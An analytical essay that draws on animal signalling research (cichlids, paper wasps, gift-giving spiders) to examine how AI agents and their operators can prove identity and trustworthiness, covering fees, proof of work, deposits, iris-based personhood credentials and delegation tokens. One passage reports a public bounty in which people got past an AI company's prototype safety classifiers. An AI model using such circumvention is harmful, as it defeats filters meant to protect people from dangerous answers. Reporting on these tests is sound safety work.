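In this model, the ornament starts as a useful trait. A bird's tail has a best length for flying, which is greater for birds of higher quality. Females begin to prefer longer tails, and males then grow them somewhat longer than is good for flying. A weak male who copies a strong male's tail has a tail further from his own best length, so it handicaps him more than it does the strong male. This difference requires no special assumption about costs.

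How much males exaggerate their tails depends on β, the rate at which the best tail length for flying rises with quality. A steep rise makes faking very costly, so strong males hardly need to exaggerate. If the rise is slow, weak males can nearly match strong ones, who then have to grow much longer tails to stand out. With the model's other quantities set to 1, the excess length of high-quality males approaches 1/β, which is half a unit when β is 2 and two units when β is 0.5. Large costs therefore arise when the underlying difference between good and bad senders is hard to see.

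The remaining disagreement is partly about terminology. Penn and Számadó want biologists to retire the handicap principle, whereas Biernaskie and colleagues keep handicaps as one end of a continuum that starts with cost-free signals. But both sides agree that honesty requires the signal to have a lower net benefit for a cheat than for an honest sender.

Defenders can also point to *Why not lie*, which describes an experiment where one blue jay sent signals to another in a game and the researchers varied the cost of signalling. Signallers were honest whatever the cost of signalling when the birds' interests agreed. When their interests conflicted, signallers deceived their partners if the cost was low and did so far less if it was high. This is good evidence that costs can matter. But raising the cost of all signals also raises the cost of lying, so the result fits the critics' account as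 well.

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) tried to separate the two explanations in an experiment with 196 students in Budapest, reported in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*. Some students played senders of high or low quality, and others played receivers, who decided whether to reward a sender after seeing which of two symbols the sender had sent. Receivers earned money by rewarding high-quality senders and refusing the others, but every sender wanted the reward. Depending on the condition, high-quality senders paid 100 forints to send the more expensive symbol, paid nothing, or earned 100 forints by sending it. The researchers separately varied how much more this symbol cost than the other one.

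| Extra cost of the more expensive symbol | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 forints for both types | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 58% |

The cost to honest senders had little effect on how often signals were honest. Signals were honest 59% of the time when sending them earned money, 57% when it was free and 60% when it cost money. The difference in cost between the two types of sender mattered much more, as the critics had predicted. But a signal with the right costs can still fail because people haven't learned to use it. Receivers in the best condition were right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The students had 20 rounds to learn a code of meaningless symbols, and by the end only about 65% of high-quality senders were using the symbol that would have identified them.

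### Badges that rivals test

Some animals have markings that appear to show strength but take almost no resources to produce. If the critics are right, such a marking can stay reliable only if something penalizes lying, and the obvious candidate is the reaction of other animals.

The Princess of Burundi cichlid, a small fish from Lake Tanganyika, has a dark horizontal stripe on its face. In *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues (2017) first staged fights between 20 pairs of similar fish and found that the losers' stripes quickly turned pale. They then tested the effects of darkening the stripe, paling it, or applying a sham treatment that left it unchanged. Each fish received two of the three treatments in random order and then faced its reflection in a mirror, which cichlids attack as if it were a rival. Reflections with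 darkened stripes drew 2.6 times as many attacks as control reflections, and those with paled stripes, a false signal of weakness, drew 1.5 times as many.

The fish in the mirror could not hurt anyone, so the experiment measured the willingness to punish rather than the damage done. The altered stripes were darker or paler than those of any untreated fish, so the cichlids may have reacted partly to a strange face. The stripe is also a poor model for a track record because it shows whether a fish is willing to fight at that moment, and it did not predict who would win the next contest.

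The paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* has a more permanent badge, the black spots on its face. In the northern United States, queens whose spots are more broken and wavy tend to be better fighters. According to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale altered the spots with model-airplane paint in 2004 and found that this led to extra fighting with rivals, while paint that preserved the natural pattern did not.

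This left open how a wasp could know that a rival's spots were false. Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, answered this by changing spots and behavior separately. They painted some wasps to look stronger, gave others a hormone mimic that makes wasps more dominant, did both to a third group, and gave a fourth sham versions of both treatments. Each wasp then spent two hours with an untreated stranger, in a total of 81 trials.

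Wasps that only looked stronger received more aggression than any other group. Wasps that only acted stronger were not attacked more often, but they had trouble getting rivals to submit. Wasps that both looked and acted stronger had neither problem, even though their badges were just as fake. Rivals apparently compared each wasp's badge with its behavior.

This also explains why a wasp would punish a liar. If a rival looks strong but behaves weakly, the wasp benefits from continuing to fight because it will probably win, so it doesn't have to be acting for the good of the colony. Tibbetts and Izzo note that wasps tend to accept a badge without testing it in short contests over things of little value, and to test it when the prize is worth more.

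Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, simulated a society loosely based on these wasps. It had 3,000 agents at three levels of strength, and 85% of them began as liars. The winner of a fight took part of the loser's resources, and took more if the loser had lied. Under the harshest penalties, lying eventually disappeared. Under somewhat milder penalties, some lying persisted, and how much depended on the agents' strength.

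The evidence from Europe, where the wasp comes from, is much less favorable. Green and Field (2010), in *Interpopulation variation in status signalling in the paper wasp Polistes dominulus*, altered badges in a Spanish population and found no sign that rivals took notice. Green, Leadbeater and colleagues (2013), in *Clypeal patterning in the paper wasp Polistes dominulus*, followed wild Spanish wasps through a nesting season. They found no relationship between badges and number of offspring (252 queens in shared nests), rank (97 queens) or survival (118 queens). They also cite an Italian study in which badges were unrelated to rank or survival.

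One possible reason is that European wasps have fewer facial markings for rivals to judge. Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues (2011), in *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps*, compared six populations and found that Italian wasps had the least broken patterns. They note that many queens in Italy and Spain have plain yellow faces without spots. If this is the reason, the American results may be correct for places like Michigan, where rivals notice and test the markings, but may not apply to the same species in Spain.

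### Gifts with nothing inside

Males of the spider *Pisaura mirabilis* court females with an insect wrapped in silk. The wrapping hides the contents, and some males wrap an empty insect shell instead. When researchers opened 16 gifts from males in the field, 38% contained only such shells.

In *Worthless donations*, Albo, Winther and colleagues (2011) gave some male spiders flies and others only inedible items, such as cotton bals and dried flower heads. Of the 13 males that wrapped and offered a worthless item, 12 mated, about the same success rate as for males with real flies. Only one of the six that courted without a gift mated. But the females discovered the fraud when they tried to eat, and the males that had deceived them had significantly less time to transfer sperm, so they probably fathered fewer offspring from the mating.

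In another gift-giving spider, *Paratrechalea ornata*, males that cheat seem to lose nothing. Mating ends before the female could finish eating a gift, and earlier studies found that worthless gifts were as successful as food. In field samples from one population, 30% to 80% of gifts were worthless. In *Beyond the prey*, Pavón-Peláez, Franco-Trecu and colleagues (2022) repeatedly offered 18 males both a live fly and empty insect skins. The males wrapped the fly 53 times and a skin 18 times, so some chose to cheat even when a real gift was available.

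Males put more time and silk into the worthless gifts than into the flies. The silk may itself be an honest signal of the male's condition, which would explain why females accept it, but it doesn't indicate whether there is a meal inside. A buyer impressed by an expensive package likewise has to ask which quality the expense reveals.

The two spider species differ largely in when the female discovers that a male's gift is worthless. A *Pisaura* female discovers it in time to cut the mating short, while a *Paratrechalea* female discovers it too late. An AI agent that completes a payment in a second is closer to the *Paratrechalea* case, unless the client can hold the payment until someone has checked the work.

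### A face that cannot be changed

Another paper wasp, *Polistes fuscatus*, has yellow, brown and black facial markings that show individual identity rather than strength. The markings vary a great deal, which lets wasps recognize each other and remember who won the last fight, so familiar wasps fight less. *Seeing life in the teeming world* reports that these wasps learn the faces of their own species faster than they learn pictures of caterpillars or geometric patterns.

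*Heritable variation in colour patterns mediating individual recognition* (Sheehan, Choo and Tibbetts, 2017) examined 856 female wasps from 83 nests. Inherited differences accounted for more than 90% of the variation in each of three facial markings. Earlier work had found that how well a wasp was fed as a larva had little effect on its markings, as one would expect if they show identity rather than condition. It had also found that wasps with rare patterns benefit because others recognize them more easily.

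Other wasps don't have to test these facial markings or punish false ones. The markings take almost nothing to produce and don't indicate a wasp's quality by themselves. They are useful because other wasps remember what they have learned about the wasp who has them, and she can't escape that reputation because she can't grow a new face.

This is how a track record is supposed to work, but an AI agent's identifier isn't tied to the agent the way a wasp's is tied to the wasp. An operator can rename an agent or put a different agent behind the old name. A name can be easy to create, as long as it is bound to something the operator can't easily replace. Without that, clients have only badges to rely on, which they need to test.

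### Tests that only a good agent finds cheap

A flat registration fee costs every operator the same, as in the equal-cost column of Spence's table. Paying it could still distinguish operators if they differ in what they gain from being registered. One who expects to serve clients for years can earn back a fee that would deter someone who expects to be expelled within a week. But the fee can also select the wrong operators. A thief who expects to take 5,000 dollars on the first job will pay a 1,000-dollar fee, while an honest operator who expects to earn 600 dollars in total will stay away.

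A difficult task is a better signal, at least of competence. Suppose a client sets a new bookkeeping problem whose answer is easy to check, and each attempt costs an operator 10 dollars in computing. The operator of a competent agent that succeeds in half of its attempts spends 20 dollars on average to pass, while the operator of an incompetent agent that succeeds once in 50 attempts spends 500 dollars. If passing brings in 200 dollars of new business, only the competent agent's operator has a reason to take the test.

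Such a test can go out of date. In the same example, if computing becomes ten times cheaper, the incompetent agent can pass for 50 dollars, well below the 200 that passing is worth. The client then has to make the problem harder or limit the number of attempts. If incompetent agents improve until they succeed once in three attempts, they need 30 dollars to pass and competent ones need 20, so almost no price separates the two. This is the shallow slope that Biernaskie and colleagues describe, where good senders have to send extravagant signals to stand out.

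A test also says little about the agent that turns up for work unless the client knows it is the same one. An operator can rent a better model for an hour to pass it. (The expense of training a model is useful evidence only on a similar condition, namely that somebody can prove which model it paid for.)

Tests of competence don't show honesty, either. The operator who plans to rob the small firm may have an agent that would pass any test of bookkeeping. To separate thieves from honest operators, the firm needs a request that is expensive only for thieves. For example, it could let the agent prepare payments but insist on approving every new payee itself. An honest operator might lose 50 dollars' worth of convenience, whereas a thief would lose the chance to take 5,000 dollars. Refusing this condition is therefore some evidence of dishonesty.

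This signal comes close to the critics' ideal, because it burdens honest senders very little and does not depend on anyone's past. It stops working once the client lifts the restriction. A patient thief can accept the restriction for 200 jobs and then ask the client to lift it. The client therefore has to keep the restriction for as long as theft remains tempting, or fall back on deterrence.

The wasps' behavior suggests how clients could treat a badge such as a "verified" mark. A client with little to lose can accept it without checking, but one about to hand over a bank account should check whether the agent's behavior matches the badge, and will do so out of self-interest. This protects other clients only if being caught harms the operator. A wasp caught bluffing faces a long fight, but an operator who fails one client's check can try the next client.

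### Commitments by AI companies

AI companies also try to signal that they are careful by publishing safety policies, paying for outside tests or delaying products. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorted such signals into four types by when the sender bears the cost. They took the idea from research on how governments convince each other that they mean what they say.

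| Type of signal | When the sender pays | An example from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking a public commitment | A promise to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Licensing or registration requirements |
| Installment costs | In the future, over a sustained period | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can offset the cost | Investment in more interpretable models |

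Spence's condition suggests that these types are not equally informative. A sunk cost works much like the registration fee, since a careless company with the same money can pay it just as easily. It shows that the company has resources and expects to profit from being trusted. Installment costs are slightly better, because a company that only wanted a good headline will be tempted to stop paying, and outsiders may notice when it does. Reducible costs can separate companies if careful ones recover more of the money. A developer that uses interpretability research to find faults gets something back for its investment, while one that funds it for show does not.

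Tying hands is the type of signal closest to those of Enquist's animals. A company loses little by making a promise it keeps, but if it breaks the promise, it damages its reputation, loses customers or perhaps loses a lawsuit. The signal therefore has value only if outsiders can detect a broken promise and will penalize the company for it. A vague promise is hard to break, so honest and dishonest companies alike risk little by making one.

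Exceptions have a similar effect. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets out which safeguards its most capable models need. The new version lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. There may be good reasons for such a clause, and OpenAI promised to disclose any use of it. But the clause reduces the penalty for backing out when competition is fiercest, which is when outsiders most want to know whether the company will keep its word.

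A better example of unequal costs is Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 to break a prototype of its "constitutional classifiers", filters meant to stop its model from answering dangerous questions. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get past all eight levels, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single method that worked on every level. A company with strong filters could expect to keep most of its money and gain good publicity, while one with weak filters would have paid out quickly and embarrassed itself. Four participants got past all eight levels within about a week, one of them with a single method, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total.

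The sums are trivial for a company of that size, so the company mainly risked embarrassment. The outcome was more informative than the offer because it showed that the filters were hard but not impossible to beat, which spending on a safety department would not have revealed. But it applied only to a prototype and to questions about chemical weapons, and it is little evidence of how the company would behave if a safeguard threatened its sales.

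## Making each new identity expensive

An operator who steals with the bookkeeping agent has to buy a new name, which so far has cost 1,000 dollars. A new identifier could instead require computation, locked capital, waiting time, human effort, or a place on a list that allows only one per person or company.

| What a new identifier uses up | How others can check it | Honest users it may keep out | Whether capable AI makes it cheaper |
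|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A payment record | People with little money or no bank card | No, but AI can make a fake identity more profitable |
| Computation | A puzzle with an answer that is quick to verify | Owners of slow devices | Only indirectly, for instance by helping to hijack computers |
| Locked capital | A balance that a third party holds | Small operators without savings | No, but thefts may become larger and harder to detect |
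| Waiting time | The date of registration | Newcomers with urgent work | No, but AI can keep waiting accounts looking active |
| Human effort | A puzzle, a video call or a meeting | People with disabilities or little free time | Yes, if the work happens on a screen |
| A place on a limited list | Documents, a body scan or a company register | People without papers, or unwilling to give a scan | Yes for remote checks, hardly for checks in person |

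### What fake accounts cost

Most online platforms text a code to new users' phones. The code is meant to show that a person is signing up, but in practice it works as a small entry fee, because a working phone number costs money. Vendors with thousands of real or virtual SIM cards openly sell these codes to people who want fake accounts.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge track the prices daily with the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the index. According to the university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), the researchers identified 17 vendors and kept the ten with the most traffic. The index uses four of these at a time and keeps the others in reserve.

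Between July 2024 and July 2025, a code cost $4.93 on average in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and photo-ID rules apply. The average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. Prices also varied by platform, with worldwide averages of $0.10 for X, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

These are asking prices, and a code doesn't always produce an account. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which many platforms block. If buyers have to pay for failed attempts, an account at 26 cents per code costs $1.24 from the worse vendor and no more than 29 cents from the better one. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely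 trivial", according to the Jerusalem Post.

Strict rules in Japan don't protect a platform whose users can't see where an account comes from, because a buyer can register the account in a cheaper country. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so a foreign number may give a fake account away. In the month before 61 national elections, fake-account prices in those countries rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, while the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. If a registry of AI agents accepted phone numbers from anywhere, a new identity would in effect cost only as much as it does in the cheapest country.

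At the average US price, creating three fake clients to praise the bookkeeping agent would cost 78 cents. A registry could charge more, but Friedman and Resnick's problem of rich and poor players would remain. AI makes the fake accounts more useful, though it doesn't make SIM cards cheaper. The Cambridge team mentions a network of 1,140 X accounts that used generative AI to hold automated conversations, which would once have required a large staff.

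### Paying with computation

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed deterring junk email with computation instead of a fee. A sender's computer would have to solve a small puzzle for each message, which would hardly bother someone writing to a friend but would burden anyone mailing a million strangers.

The puzzle has to be moderately hard to solve and very easy to check. Solving many at once must also save almost no work per puzzle, or bulk senders would do less work per message than other senders. Dwork and Naor's simplest example uses square roots in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number p. If p is 23, a square root of 13 is 6, because 6 × 6 = 36, which leaves 13. Checking this takes one multiplication. Finding the root takes about log p multiplications, or roughly a thousand for a prime of 1,024 binary digits.

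Later schemes mostly use a *hash function*, which turns any text into a string of digits that nobody can predict without computing it. In this method, known as *proof of work*, the solver keeps changing a number in the text until the result starts with enough zeros, and the checker needs to compute the hash only once. To require this work for each new identity, a registry would put the new identifier and a fresh random number into the text, so that the operator couldn't reuse the solution for a second name or prepare solutions in advance.

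Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, asked how hard the email puzzle would have to be. A spammer's computer cost about a dollar a day to own and run, and they assumed the spammer wanted to earn another dollar a day from it. At 0.1 cents per email, the highest price spammers had charged in the past, the computer had to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in those two dollars. Each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to limit the computer to that number.

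An ordinary computer sent about 60 emails a day, and this left honest users a margin of about eight times that. The margin would have been 33 times if every computer solved the puzzles at the same speed, but spammers would buy fast machines, and even the fairest puzzles then available ran four times faster on the best computers than on the worst.

Spammers could also use other people's computers. If they controlled a million infected machines, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require puzzles that take nearly six minutes each. That would limit each machine to 250 messages a day, which is only about four times normal use.

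Laurie and Clayton then looked at the email records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Based on daily totals, the two limits would have blocked 0.6% and 1.6% of these customers. But many people turned on their computers only shortly before sending several emails, and based on hourly totals, the scheme would have inconvenienced 5% and 13%. Exceptions for mailing lists or trusted senders could help, but Laurie and Clayton expected a scheme with many exceptions to be complicated and fragile.

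Their objection applies less directly to identities. An honest operator registers once, not 60 times a day, so the puzzle can take hours. But a trusted name can be worth far more than a spam email. At a dollar a day per computer, a puzzle as expensive as a 1,000-dollar fee would keep one computer busy for 1,000 days. The honest bookkeeper would wait almost three years or pay a data center to solve it, while a criminal with a million infected computers would get 1,000 names a day for free.

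Requiring computation can still discourage casual mass sign-ups. If Moltbook had required ten seconds of computation per sign-up, one computer would have needed 116 days to register the million accounts that Gal Nagli's agent created. A hundred rented computers could have done it in a little over a day.

Dwork and Naor weren't very worried that someone might find a shortcut to a puzzle, because whoever runs the system could switch to another puzzle. Switching ends a spammer's advantage, but it protects an identity registry less well, because names someone had already obtained with the shortcut would remain valid unless the registry made everyone register again.

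### Who decides that a deposit is lost

A *deposit* deters theft much as an entry fee does, but an honest operator gets it back, so its main cost is the interest the money could have earned elsewhere.

The operator of the bookkeeping agent can steal G = 5,000 dollars and would lose standing worth S = 4,000 dollars if caught. If clients detect a share p of thefts and the operator then also forfeits a deposit D, stealing doesn't pay when p(D + S) is at least G. The smallest sufficient deposit is therefore

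D = G/p − S

| Share of thefts detected | Deposit needed | Yearly cost at 5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| All | $1,000 | $50 |
| Half | $6,000 | $300 |
| One in five | $21,000 | $1,050 |
| One in ten | $46,000 | $2,300 |

Unlike an entry fee, a deposit can also grow with the damage an agent could do. If half of thefts are detected, the deposit must rise by 10,000 dollars for each additional client who gives the agent access to a similar account. An agent with forty such clients would need a deposit of 396,000 dollars. The operator must not be able to use the same money to back several names, or to withdraw it before clients have had time to discover thefts. If clients review their books once a month, the money should stay locked for at least a month after the last job.

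Someone has to decide whether the operator has misbehaved. This is easy when software can check the offense. On some blockchains, participants forfeit money if they sign two conflicting versions of the same record, and the two signatures prove the offense. A bookkeeping theft is harder to judge, because someone has to find out whether a 5,000-dollar payment went to a real supplier.

Who gets the forfeited money also matters. A client who receives it has a reason to invent thefts, and a platform that keeps it has a reason to find operators guilty. Destroying the money removes both incentives but leaves the victim uncompensated.

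Wrong verdicts also weaken the deterrent. If an honest operator has a probability f of losing the deposit and standing to a false complaint, honesty pays only when

(p − f)(D + S) ≥ G

If half of thefts are detected and the risk of a false verdict is 5%, the deposit has to rise from 6,000 to about 7,100 dollars. An honest operator can then expect to lose about 560 dollars through no fault of their own. If the risk of a false verdict (f) were as high as the chance of detecting a theft (p), no deposit would deter theft, because thieves would be no more likely to lose it than honest operators.

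AI doesn't lower the cost of locking up money, but it could raise the deposit needed. If more capable agents hid their thefts so well that clients detected one in ten instead of half, the deposit would rise from $6,000 to $46,000. That would exclude many small operators, including honest ones.

### Names that wait side by side

A registry can also bar operators from using a new identifier for sensitive work for, say, 90 days. This rule requires only the registration date, and it doesn't burden honest operators who can wait.

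A waiting period is also weaker than it looks, because an operator can register any number of names and let their waiting periods overlap. If the wait is 90 days, an operator who registers one name a day has nothing to use for the first 90 days, but then gets a usable name every day. Some vendors of fake accounts already create and "farm" accounts for later sale, according to the University of Cambridge.

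A waiting period works better if each name also ties up another resource during the wait. A 1,000-dollar deposit locked for 90 days costs an honest operator with one name about 12 dollars in interest at 5% a year, while an operator with 1,000 names pays more than 12,000 dollars. Requiring regular posts or small jobs instead would be less effective, because an AI agent can do them for a thousand accounts at once.

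### Showing up in person

Websites have long tried to require some human effort for each new account. The best-known test is the CAPTCHA, a small puzzle such as picking out the traffic lights in a set of photographs. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues considered such tests inadequate against sophisticated AI in *Personhood credentials* (2024), and also doubted checks that rely on selfies or live video. A CAPTCHA can still slow down a crude script, but passing one no longer shows that a person is present.

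Physical presence is much harder to fake. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where everyone who wants a pseudonym comes to a meeting and receives one token without showing identification. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can collect a second token at another one. This comes close to meeting Douceur's requirement that all tests run at the same moment. Everyone also brings the same amount of the tested resource, which is one body.

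The organizers still have to be honest, since they could give extra tokens to their friends. People who are ill, live far away or work at that hour miss out, and parties have to take place regularly so that newcomers can join. AI doesn't make this system easier to cheat, but a cheat can pay people to attend and hand over their tokens.

### One credential per person

Adler and colleagues propose a more general version called a *personhood credential*. An issuer, such as a government or a company, checks that someone is a real person and gives them at most one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a credential without showing which one.

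In a typical design, the holder's phone keeps a secret number that the issuer has signed without seeing it, much as in Friedman and Resnick's sealed envelope. When the holder joins a website, the phone calculates

pseudonym = H(secret, name of the website)

where H is a hash function. It also sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the website that the pseudonym comes from a properly signed secret but reveals nothing else about the secret. The same phone always produces the same pseudonym for the same website, so the website can limit each person to one account and keep a banned user out. Another website receives a different pseudonym, and the two can't match them, even with the issuer's help.

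In 2024, Adler and colleagues based their case on AI's inability to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. Whether cryptography can be broken depends on the particular algorithm. If anyone, human or AI, found a way to break the algorithm that protects the credentials, issuers would have to replace it quickly, because a forger could otherwise create as many "people" as they liked.

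The best-known attempt at one identity per person is World ID, from a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. Its "orb" scans a person's iris and turns the image into a numerical code. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that about 17.9 million people had signed up by April, only some 1.1 million of them in North America. Users can also verify themselves with a government ID or a selfie, and each company that uses World ID decides which methods to accept. Accepting selfies saves customers a trip to an orb but gives the company much weaker evidence that each account belongs to a different person.

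Some people have sold their World IDs. In 2023 The Block relayed a Chinese news site's report that buyers in China were paying as little as $30 for iris scans taken in Cambodia and Africa. World, then called Worldcoin, acknowledged "a few hundred instances" in which people had taken money to sign up for an ID that went to someone else's app.

Thirty dollars is more than a hundred times the average price of an American phone code, so a list like this could make a thousand fake clients much more expensive to create. It does little to prevent the bookkeeping theft, because that operator needs only one new name, and 30 dollars is a small expense for someone about to steal 5,000.

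### The privacy objection

To stop people signing up twice, an issuer has to collect something they can't easily change, such as an iris scan. This makes a leak especially serious, since nobody can get new irises. In 2024 The Straits Times' *Queues spotted in S'pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency* reported that India, Kenya, Spain and Portugal had taken action against Worldcoin over privacy, and that Hong Kong had ordered it to stop operating there. EPIC, an American privacy group, says companies increasingly want personal data. Many are willing to pay third parties for datasets, and some, like Worldcoin, pay consumers directly.

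The company's chief privacy officer replied that the orbs delete each scan once they have verified the person, and that nobody can trace the remaining code back to the user. This reply addresses the worry about stolen images, if one trusts the company to keep its promises, but it is less informative about whether the issuer can track people across the internet.

Adler and colleagues' cryptographic reply is stronger, because their design would prevent the issuer from tracking people even if it wanted to. They also point out that platforms overrun by fake accounts might otherwise demand legal names, and cite a Chinese proposal for a national system linking online activity to legal identities. An anonymous credential would intrude less, but it would not hide a user's internet address or writing style, and people would still have to show the issuer their documents or have their eyes scanned at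 the start.

This privacy weakens track records. If a marketplace bans the bookkeeping agent's operator for the theft, the operator can join another marketplace under an unrelated pseudonym and lose only the standing built up on the first. Some designs could let honest operators carry a good record across by proving that both pseudonyms are theirs, but operators with bad records would not offer that proof.

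### Paying people to be someone else

Checking that a different human is behind each account doesn't show who controls the account. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes what happened on Idena, a blockchain network launched in 2019 that tried to give every person one account, one vote and an equal reward.

Idena verified members with timed puzzles rather than documents or body scans. Every one to three weeks, all members went online at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles, picking in each the arrangement of pictures that told a story. A few quick people could manage two accounts, and very rarely three. Up to May 2022, bots failed to create fake accounts this way. Today's AI models are far better with pictures, so the puzzles would probably no longer keep bots out.

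Idena also made its accounts hard to sell. A fifth of each account's earnings stayed locked as a deposit, and withdrawing it destroyed the account's verified status. A seller could therefore take the buyer's money, withdraw the deposit and leave the buyer with a worthless account. Someone had to solve the puzzles again every few weeks to keep the account active.

Some operators paid people to solve the puzzles instead of buying accounts from them, and kept the secret keys that controlled the accounts and their earnings. Ohlhaver and colleagues call these operators "puppeteers". In December 2020 a Russian operator admitted to finding more than 500 willing participants, and an Indonesian operator later turned out to have more than 1,400 paid accounts.

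This was profitable because an account's median reward was $14 per round for about 15 minutes of work, which cost about 18 cents in Indonesia and 55 cents in Russia at the median wages that Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate. As with phone codes, the price of an identity depended on where it was cheapest, not on what giving it up would cost an average person.

In March 2021, Idena let members openly join pools that ran the software for them, so operators no longer needed members' keys. Its developers hoped this would reveal the hidden groups, but it also made pools cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network, while independent accounts fell from 62% to 27%. By the end, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of the accounts.

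These numbers depend on inferences about who controlled the accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts and counted pools that sent each other money as one operator, which left 23 operators. In every pool, accounts transacted at the same moment or one right after another, and earnings flowed to the operator, which suggests that one party held the keys. Some members may have knowingly handed over their keys, as they might let a company manage a wallet. But pool members no longer had to do this, and Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that so many informed customers would have led to at least a few public disputes. One of the three researchers founded Idena and another also owned its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

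The pools did much worse in votes than in money. Idena counted each pool as one voter, so in May 2022 the large pools held 61% of the accounts but only 2.4% of the votes. A registry of AI agents could likewise count all of one operator's agents as one, if it knew who the operator was. Idena's operators had a reason to reveal themselves, because an open pool was cheaper to run than hundreds of separate accounts. If the lost votes had mattered more to them than the savings, many would probably have stayed hidden.

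### Connecting an agent to its principal

An AI agent can't attend a pseudonym party or have its iris scanned, but a person or company can vouch for it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could then look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions.

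*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent could prove whom it acts for. It extends the protocols that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. One token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third states what the user allows the agent to do. For instance, the owner of the small firm could sign a token that lets the bookkeeping agent prepare payments of up to 500 dollars until Friday. The bank would check the signature and refuse anything beyond that limit.

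World has built a simpler system of this kind. *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) reported in March that World had launched AgentKit, which lets verified people lend their proof of personhood to AI agents. By October, the company was also offering proof-of-personhood checks to banks, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

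Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes how this works in the company's search service for AI agents. The agent signs a challenge with its key, and Exa looks up that key in a public registry, which returns an anonymous number for the person behind the agent. Each person gets 100 free requests a month for each of two functions, however many agents they have. Users pay for any further requests, and for all requests from agents that aren't in the registry. Honest users without a World ID can still use the service by paying, but anyone who wants a million free requests a month would need to find thousands of people willing to lend their identities.

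World also tested the system with a sale of 500 hats, limited to one per person. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reports that agents found the shop and placed the orders, and that extra agents didn't entitle anyone to extra hats. This shows that the one-per-person limit works when little is at stake. It is weak evidence about what would happen with a bank account, because hardly anyone would pay 30 dollars for another person's identity to get a second hat.

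Common standards are at an early stage. In April 2026, a group formed at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, to work on a protocol for agent identity registries (W3C, *Call for Participation in Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group*, 2026). In August, Zagarella's *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records* (2026) proposed a way to trace an agent's authority back to a verified human, even when that authority has passed through several other agents. It is one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not endorsed it. Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the gaps that month.

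Many commercial agents will act for companies rather than individuals, so a registry that limits identities would need to know who owns each company. An anonymous credential lets a bank block the person behind an agent but not sue them.

A reliable link to the principal could reduce the deposits that honest operators need. Suppose that the bookkeeping operator runs ten agents, each with standing worth 4,000 dollars, and that clients drop all ten if they catch one stealing. If half of thefts are detected, deterring a single theft of 5,000 dollars requires putting 10,000 dollars at risk. The operator already has 40,000 dollars of standing to lose, so it needs no deposit. But if all ten agents could steal 5,000 dollars on the same day, and clients had an even chance of discovering the whole scheme, the operator would need a deposit of 60,000 dollars, or 6,000 per agent, the same as if the agents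 were not linked.

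## Ratings that fake accounts cannot inflate cheaply

The operator of the bookkeeping agent could create three fake clients for 78 cents and have them praise the agent. A registry can raise the price of each fake client, but it can also calculate ratings so that even three thousand fake clients have very little influence.

### Copying a whole marketplace

Suppose a marketplace gives every account a public score based on who has praised whom. If the formula treats all accounts alike, as a plain average of star ratings does, a score depends only on an account's place in the record of praise, not on whose account it is. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, call such ratings symmetric. They proved that no symmetric rating resists fake accounts, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score.

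In the proof, an attacker copies the entire marketplace. If it has 1,000 accounts, the attacker registers 1,000 more and has them praise each other in the same pattern as the originals. The record now has two identical halves, and a formula that ignores names must give both halves the same scores. The copy of the best-rated account is therefore rated as highly as the original, and it is the only fake account the attacker needs to use.

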